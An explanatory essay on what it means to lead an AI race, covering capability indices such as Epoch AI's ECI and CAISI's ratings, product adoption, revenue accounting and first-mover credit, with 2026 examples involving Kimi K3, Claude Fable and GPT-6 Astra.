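# How to measure who is ahead in an AI race: capability lead, product lead and first-mover credit

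## What it can mean to be ahead in AI

People who call a company or country "ahead" in artificial intelligence can mean different things. They may mean that it has built the model that can do the hardest tasks, that it sells the most widely used product, that it reached a milestone first, or that it has an unreleased model stronger than any it has released. One developer can lead in all four ways, but often the leaders differ, and much of the argument about an "AI race" is between people who mean different things by "ahead".

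On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a large language model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that America's commanding lead was gone. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed K3's results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and concluded that it trailed the best American systems by months. According to NDTV's *Kimi K3 vs OpenAI*, Moonshot itself conceded in its launch notes that K3's overall performance was behind that of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers. O'Brien (2026), in the Associated Press article *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, quoted one specialist who thought K3 might be the biggest release of the year and another who called the response an overreaction. They may well all have had the facts right, but they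 disagreed about which facts make a developer the leader.

### The basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training on huge amounts of data until the model can answer questions or write code. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. To do a job with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

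Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but customers can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, only through its developer's service. This matters for leadership because the developer of a closed model can restrict it, withdraw it or charge for every use, while other companies can host an open model and undercut its developer's prices. Most of the strong open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, attributes this more to practicality than to doctrine, saying that Chinese laboratories needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, and that open release was the way to get them. Lambert says their core aim is much the same as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, to build the best model they can.

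A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Since the frontier keeps moving, a model's rank holds only for a given date. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

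The gap between two models can also be measured in score or in time, and news reports tend to switch between the two. A gap in score is the difference between the models' results on a test. A gap in time is usually how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives both for one comparison. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and by four months. Together, those figures imply that the frontier was climbing about two points a month. If it had been climbing four points a month, the same 8-point gap would have been a lag of two months.

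Percentages are harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent by October. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent in March. These figures can hardly be measuring the same quantity. A small percentage may also reflect a benchmark that has become too easy. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, and once every strong model scores near the maximum, their scores can differ only slightly.

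### From trained model to adoption

A system goes through several stages between the end of training and everyday use. Anthropic's strongest line of models in the first half of 2026 is a convenient example because some of its dates are public and scaling01 collected them.

Outsiders do not know when Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had internal access from February 24, according to the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. However, scaling01 warns that the staff may have had a different version from the one the card describes. A limited release followed on April 7, under a program called Project Glasswing. The general release came on June 9, fifteen weeks after the first staff access, but it was of a different model, Claude Fable 5. Fable is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, scaling01 thinks,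 meaning that Anthropic trained it on the larger model's outputs, with extra safety training.

General release is also reversible. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before K3's launch, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A government cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

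A company can also lead in its product, which is the app, subscription or programming interface that customers use, including its harness, price, safeguards and computing capacity. The product can differ a good deal from the model that evaluators test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' testing bodies, compared K3's hacking skills with those of closed American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to reduce refusals and see the most the models could do, but customers had the safeguards on. A shortage of computing capacity can limit customers as much as safeguards do. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because its computers could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

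Adoption is the last stage, when people and companies choose the product and go on using it. In the 30 days to early October the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. China Daily mentions in the same report that some other Chinese models scored above DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's tests, so even within one country the most-used model and the highest-scoring one were different. (OpenRouter sees only the traffic that passes through it, which leaves out everyone who buys from a developer directly.)

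In mid-July 2026, the answer to who was ahead could differ at nearly every stage. Nobody outside the laboratories knew who had the strongest trained model, though scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished successors to their public models. Mythos Preview was the strongest known system in internal use or limited release, and scaling01 placed it well above K3. K3 was close behind the American leaders among generally released models and ahead of them on a few tests. It was about to become the strongest model whose weights anyone could download. As a product, it had more customers than Moonshot could serve. Companies had begun adopting cheaper Chinese models in place of premium ones before K3 existed, at least on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

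### Four views of who leads

Evaluators mostly look for a capability lead. A developer has one when its model can do harder tasks than any rival's, or do tasks more reliably, under comparable conditions. For example, CAISI (2026) ran the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models through the same suite of benchmarks to measure how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged.

Investors and sales teams care more about a product lead, which means having the AI product that more people choose, use or pay for, regardless of the underlying model. Axios wrote that K3 was forcing Silicon Valley to consider that building the smartest models "may no longer be enough to win."

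First-mover credit is the recognition a developer gets for doing or selling something before others. Company historians, including companies that write their own history, give it. Lambert gives some to DeepSeek for R1, its January 2025 model, because the firm moved faster than many American companies to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Security analysts tend to look at the strongest model a developer has, including unreleased ones, because its staff can use a model for research or hacking before it goes on sale. scaling01 uses this view to explain why K3 appeared to catch up, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their best models while the law on releasing them was uncertain.

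### What governments and companies do with the answer

People in Washington cite the size of the lead in at least two disputes, one of which is over chip export controls. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, when some experts thought American AI was three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). After Kimi K3, Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cited analysts who took the narrower gap as a sign of the controls' limits. But Chinese companies have also obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, as Axios pointed out, so a strong Chinese model may be evidence that the controls leak. That is a reason to enforce them better and not obviously a reason to drop them. By late November the outlook had reversed, and *Beijing’s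 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) named export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The other dispute is about slowing down. Heads of AI companies have argued that they cannot, because China might catch up, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used K3 to argue for what he calls "permissionless innovation." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with a proposal Anthropic had made five weeks earlier to let the government block unsafe frontier models. A long lead would help Anthropic's case, since a country that is months ahead can use some of that time for testing. But such a rule applies to models before their release, so the lead that matters is the one in unreleased models. The claim that America's lead was gone rested largely on public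 rankings of released models, including a ranking of how well they code web pages.

Companies cite their position in the race to recruit staff and win customers, and investors factor it into valuations. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. K3's launch seemed to unsettle shareholders who had assumed that American firms could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. Few people who describe the race are neutral. Lambert observes in Interconnects that model makers have a reason to hype their models' capabilities and their competitors have a reason to hype the risks. He proposes using evaluators who are independent of the companies with the most at stake.

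### From a company's lead to a country's

Companies train models such as K3 and Fable, so analysts who say that the United States leads China are usually comparing the best model from each country. Epoch AI does this with its index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. This method is right for some purposes, such as estimating when anyone in a country will be able to do something dangerous, because one capable developer is enough.

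Judging a country by its best model makes its standing depend on very few firms. Lambert ranked developers by their best public model just after K3 came out and had Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Moonshot third, followed by SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, China would lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues more generally that only a handful of American companies can build frontier-grade models, while dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive ones. The Chinese firms have varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model that was among the three most popular on OpenRouter by the end of the month. Gul sees two advantages in this breadth: no single failure would take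 China out of contention, and rivals find it hard to know where the next strong model will come from. CAISI (2025) had noticed the same growing depth in its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model. Still, having a dozen good models is not the same as having a better one, and a country short of chips presumably has fewer for each developer if it divides them among more firms.

A comparison of best models also leaves out chips. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies, and run them faster, has an advantage, which is why scaling01 thinks the index understates the American lead. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said in China Daily that China has built a lot of computing capacity, but that its domestic chips often use different software systems and developers lose time adapting their models to each.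 But Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips, and a report cited by CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, estimates that Huawei could meet half of China's domestic demand for computing by 2028.

The third omission is how widely AI is used. Gul writes that China cares more than the United States about practical applications and spreading AI through its economy. A country that does this well may gain more from a slightly weaker model than its rival gains from the best one. Cheap models can also spread abroad. Brookings describes Chinese models gaining users worldwide, including in the United States, because they come close to frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Ukraine is the extreme case, since CEPA calls it the world's fastest adopter of AI on the battlefield even though no European developer has a model near the top of the leaderboards. Drones that steer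 themselves through Russian jamming have raised the success rate of strikes there from as low as 20 percent to as high as 80.

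## The view that the most capable model leads

People who take this view think that a developer can quickly change its app or its prices, but not the abilities of its best model. A company can match a rival's price as soon as it is willing to earn less, but it can't just decide to have a model that solves the problems its current one fails on. Prices in November 2026 fit the claim about pricing. On November 9, Anthropic lowered the price of its top public model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI was selling its new GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, 20 percent below the model before it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

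A model's capability also limits what people can build with it. In tests before release, Anthropic's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (wrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours. A weaker model could not do these things even if it were cheaper or had a better interface.

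The military side of the argument is mostly about hacking and software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can find and develop zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's previous best model for such work scored 78.5 percent. scaling01 makes a broader argument from the length of the software tasks that AI can do, which has been doubling about every four months. Two or three more years of that would produce models that can do work that takes people months or years, and whoever controls them would have a "gigantic strategic advantage."

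Still, an attacker can do damage without the best model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, used patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is well behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 32 points in October, when the leading model had 58. Any particular attack requires only a model that is good enough, so a lead helps only with what the follower still cannot do.

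Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference shows on difficult, complex or long tasks. People who hold the capability view can accept this, since they care about the hardest tasks. They can also argue that sales depend on those tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic need a meaningful edge in performance to keep up their record growth, because many companies would gladly switch to a far cheaper open model that did the same work. If the edge in coding disappeared, he thinks, much of their business revenue might depend on customer relationships, inertia and better products.

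Ability can appear to change quickly, though. Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 50 on October 27, and by November 17 Google had one that scored 60. Google had presumably been working on the newer model for much longer, but anyone who watched only public releases saw a ten-point rise in three weeks.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Even very hard tests saturate, and testers then replace them. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) included FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among its most challenging benchmarks. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on it. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in January 2026 because the top models had largely mastered them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In September it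 dropped another, the science test GPQA Diamond, for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The opposite problem affects weak models. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath. A benchmark can only rank models within a limited range of ability, and the best models move past that range in a few years at most. Some models also lack scores on some benchmarks, because evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks and developers choose which results to publish.

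Even on a single date, the size of the gap can depend on the benchmark. CAISI, the US government's testing center, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Both scored 96 percent on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 led by 6 points on GPQA Diamond and by 39 points on a set of difficult hacking challenges.

The choice of test can also reverse the order. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests, ranks Fable 5.2 first.

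Any method of combining benchmark scores has to account for how hard each benchmark is. A plain average of the available scores would favor models tested only on easy benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's model, step by step

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted an idea from the statistics of exams, called item response theory. They estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using one formula:

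score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent. As C rises further, the score climbs toward 100 percent more and more slowly.

The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, scores rise gradually as ability improves, so α is small.

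On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, for example, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula gives GPT-4 about 83 percent on it and GPT-5 about 93 percent. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 would score 50 percent and GPT-4 between 1 and 2 percent. The gap in scores grows from 10 points to about 48, even though the gap in capability is the same.

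The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, so about four-fifths of the scores were missing. The method still works because the sets of tests that different models took overlap. If one model has taken only an old test and another only a new one, the scores of models that took both show how much harder the new test is, which is enough to put the first two on the same scale. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

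A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The search usually finishes within seconds.

This leaves the scale undecided. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be right. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the continuously updated version, rescales the results again, and recent frontier models score in the 160s and 170s.

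A capability of 2.65 therefore means little by itself. One way to interpret it is to compare it with the scores of familiar models. OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high setting, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also compared their scores with task time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes at a given success rate. Using about 60 percent of the models for which the evaluator METR had measured a time horizon, they fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They used the remaining models to check the fit.

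Capability accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Individual benchmarks mostly did worse. Only 18 of the 38 shared enough models with METR's data to test, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. If the fitted formula, exp(3.69C − 4.58), is in minutes, it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. I would not rely on those exact times, but the agreement between capability scores and time horizons is still informative, because the capability scores did not use human working times.

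The original error bars were rough. They showed how far one model's capability could move before the overall fit became 5 percent worse, but they didn't give probabilities. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the index better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The Bayesian method assigns probabilities to a range of values for each model's capability, which makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is better than another.

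Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 on 164. That two-point lead is small compared with the range of 158 to 165 that scaling01 gave for the earlier Fable 5's score of 160. Fable 5.2 had a much clearer lead over GPT-6 Astra, with a record score of 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported in November.

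### CAISI's simpler version

CAISI uses a formula with one part fewer:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a given task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. CAISI also uses results on single tasks, whereas Epoch AI uses a benchmark's average score. It can do this because it runs the tests itself, with controlled harnesses and computing budgets, while Epoch AI gathers many of its scores from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

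CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so a domain doesn't count for more just because it has more tests. Epoch AI's method doesn't prevent this kind of overcounting, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. But weighting domains equally is also a choice that affects the result. Three of the nine benchmarks CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro are mathematics contests, on which it was within 3 points of GPT-5.5. Only one tests abstract reasoning, on which it was 33 points behind, and that test counts as much as the three contests together. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, its model was much closer to the frontier.

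CAISI reports capability in points, like chess Elo ratings. GPT-5.5 has 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, each give or take 28. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, which CAISI rounds to a threefold increase per 200 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore makes its odds on any task 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as DeepSeek's.

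If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, which means it solves the task about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves a task 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it more than 99 percent of the time, and a user would hardly notice the difference. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the rating gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's.

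These figures apply to single tasks, not benchmark averages. DeepSeek averaged 46 percent on the abstract reasoning test, close to half, but GPT-5.5 averaged 79 percent rather than 93. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that neither can do, which brings their averages closer together. A single capability number may also not fit this domain perfectly.

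### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis produces the best-known ranking by adding up weighted scores from a set of tests it picks, rather than by estimating a hidden ability. Version 5, launched on October 27, 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25 percent of the score.

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
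| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes a project would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
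| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with credit for not guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert reasoning and knowledge | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |

Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. On November 17, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60, Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with 57. The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

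Fable 5.2 ranks first on the index at its maximum setting, where it costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models. Scores also depend heavily on the effort setting. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. The ranking therefore compares models at their highest effort settings, which suits the capability view but may not reflect how most people use them.

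scaling01 objected in July that Artificial Analysis selects the weights by hand, that agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the total, and that the index ignores how difficult each test is. He would call it a measure of everyday usefulness. The weights have changed since then, but tests in which the model uses tools still make up 70 percent of version 5, going by the table in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The same table shows one clear strength, which is that 60 percent of the weight is on private tests, where developers can't train on the questions.

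The tests also keep changing, which is a larger problem for anyone tracking a race. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on version 4.3 with 53 points each, according to a post by Artificial Analysis in the archive of The Code. On version 5, a month or so later, GPT-6 Astra had 57 points and Fable 5.1 was no longer in the top three. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the same change of version. Scores from different versions can't show how fast anyone is improving, and Artificial Analysis has now launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale.

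The two kinds of index mostly agree. scaling01 found a high correlation between them and used it to estimate an ECI score of 158.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Epoch AI had one. When he calculated the score from actual benchmark results, including weak ones on FrontierMath, he got 155.5. The 2.8-point difference was within his margin of error but larger than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

### Whether ability is one number

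The main objection to all of these rankings is that models are good at different things, so there may be no single ability to measure. Ho and colleagues found signs of this in their residuals, the differences between the scores their formula predicts and models' actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a multimodal (image-and-text) benchmark, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

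They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found two patterns that explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly the general capability that the formula measures. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index. In the separate scores Lee reports for mathematics and software engineering, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, which may be true on other coding tests but isn't on Epoch AI's combined score.

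Lambert objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single "distance". He writes that the industry changes what it tests every 12 to 18 months, moving from chat and mathematics after ChatGPT to complex coding and agents more recently, so a gap on an index measures different abilities at different times. Chinese laboratories can keep up on a test in the index if developers can build training exercises that mirror it. He expects them to struggle more in newer areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is more private. He also says Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark scores but was remarkably irrelevant to the work with agents where people were adopting AI.

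Supporters of this view reply that one number still predicts most benchmark scores quite well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual results for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Anthropic now uses its own version of the ECI. According to scaling01, the overall capability of Anthropic's old model Claude 3 Opus predicts a score slightly below 50 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the actual score was 50.4 percent.

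This is a good answer to the claim that general ability doesn't exist, but it helps less in deciding who is first. Claude 2 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and when models are that far apart, almost any sensible measure will put the stronger one first. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 of each other. When models are that close, a developer's particular strengths can easily outweigh the difference in general capability.

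How much the objection matters therefore depends on which two models are being compared. GPT-5.5 matched or beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, so no weighting of them could have put DeepSeek ahead. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58 to 57. Astra was ahead on both science tests, and giving science more weight would have put it first.

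## The view that the most widely used product leads

A one-point difference on an index gives a customer little reason to prefer one model to another. People who judge the race by products look at what customers choose, because customers try a model on the actual job. A benchmark can show that a model can fix a bug or summarize a contract, but it usually doesn't show whether the model will do so every day without supervision, how long the customer has to wait, or whether the result fits the software the customer's staff already use.

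Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives this view some support. It found that by March 2026 the top models were so close together that competition was shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests, a failure rate that paying customers would quickly notice. Most benchmarks test a model working alone, but many people who use AI at work supervise and correct it as it goes.

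The top-ranked model can be a poor purchase. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, which is slow and expensive. Someone who wants many quick answers will probably pay for a lower-scoring model.

The other argument for this view is that revenue from customers pays for the next model. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 30. At the rate of the quarter that ended that day, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so it has to keep increasing sales or find the money elsewhere.

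A developer with few customers could still pay for training with money from patient investors, which slightly weakens the argument that the most widely used product leads. In June, The Decoder reported that Anthropic and OpenAI together were burning more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Investors were covering that.

A widely used product also gives its developer data, because users' conversations show where the model fails. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this improves the next model.

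### Users and business customers

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an article in the newsletter Big Technology. It had passed a billion in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still the most-used assistant in December, though Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were gaining quickly and Elon Musk's Grok had largely stalled.

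The same article warns that the companies publish different metrics. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user all year but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four. A company that reports monthly users therefore looks bigger than one with the same usage that reports weekly users. In both metrics, a person who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with the model all day.

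A product's market share can fall while its number of users grows. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share first fell below half in June, when it had more than a billion monthly users. Share can fall because the market is growing, even if no one leaves ChatGPT. It can also fall because ChatGPT users start using Gemini as well, depending on how the analyst counts them.

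The number of users also doesn't show how much they pay. In November, Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a ranking of AI apps by revenue, found that Claude had 8 percent as many users as ChatGPT but took in 21.8 percent of the money. The average Claude user brought in at least 2.7 times as much as the average ChatGPT user. The ranking covers only phone apps and leaves out companies that buy access directly.

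Analysts sometimes measure what share of businesses pay each AI developer. This measure counts a dentist's office with one subscription the same as a bank with thousands, and counts a company that pays two developers once for each. Anthropic's securities filing, as reported by EconoTimes, shows that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months ending September 30. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million. If every customer spent only the minimum for its bracket, the 250 largest would account for $2.5 billion, nearly as much as the other 11,650 combined. Anthropic could lose thirty of those 250 customers, and at least $300 million in annual revenue, with little change in its customer count.

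### How accounting changes who leads in revenue

Analysts watch revenue closely partly because casual users don't inflate it. *An update on AI's most important number* (Bye, 2026) tracks how fast it is growing at OpenAI and Anthropic. By June the two companies were taking 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder, which attributed Anthropic's rise largely to its coding tools. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

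Most headlines quote annualized revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on October 31. It takes what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days and for subscriptions over one month, then scales each up to a year. An extra $100 million of usage in those 28 days would add about $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if that extra usage were never repeated. Anthropic cautions that the number is not a forecast and that nobody outside the company has verified the data behind it.

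Anthropic and OpenAI also sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Microsoft, which further complicates comparing their revenue. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, would record only its $80. Both would end up with $80, but Anthropic's revenue would look a quarter larger. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus confirms that it counts such sales in full.

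In September, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Anthropic had most recently indicated publicly that its own would exceed $65 billion during the year, so OpenAI appeared to be ahead. Then the Financial Times saw documents in which OpenAI put its figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, and Anthropic appeared to be well ahead. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figures differ because the higher one was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, since investors wanted comparable figures.

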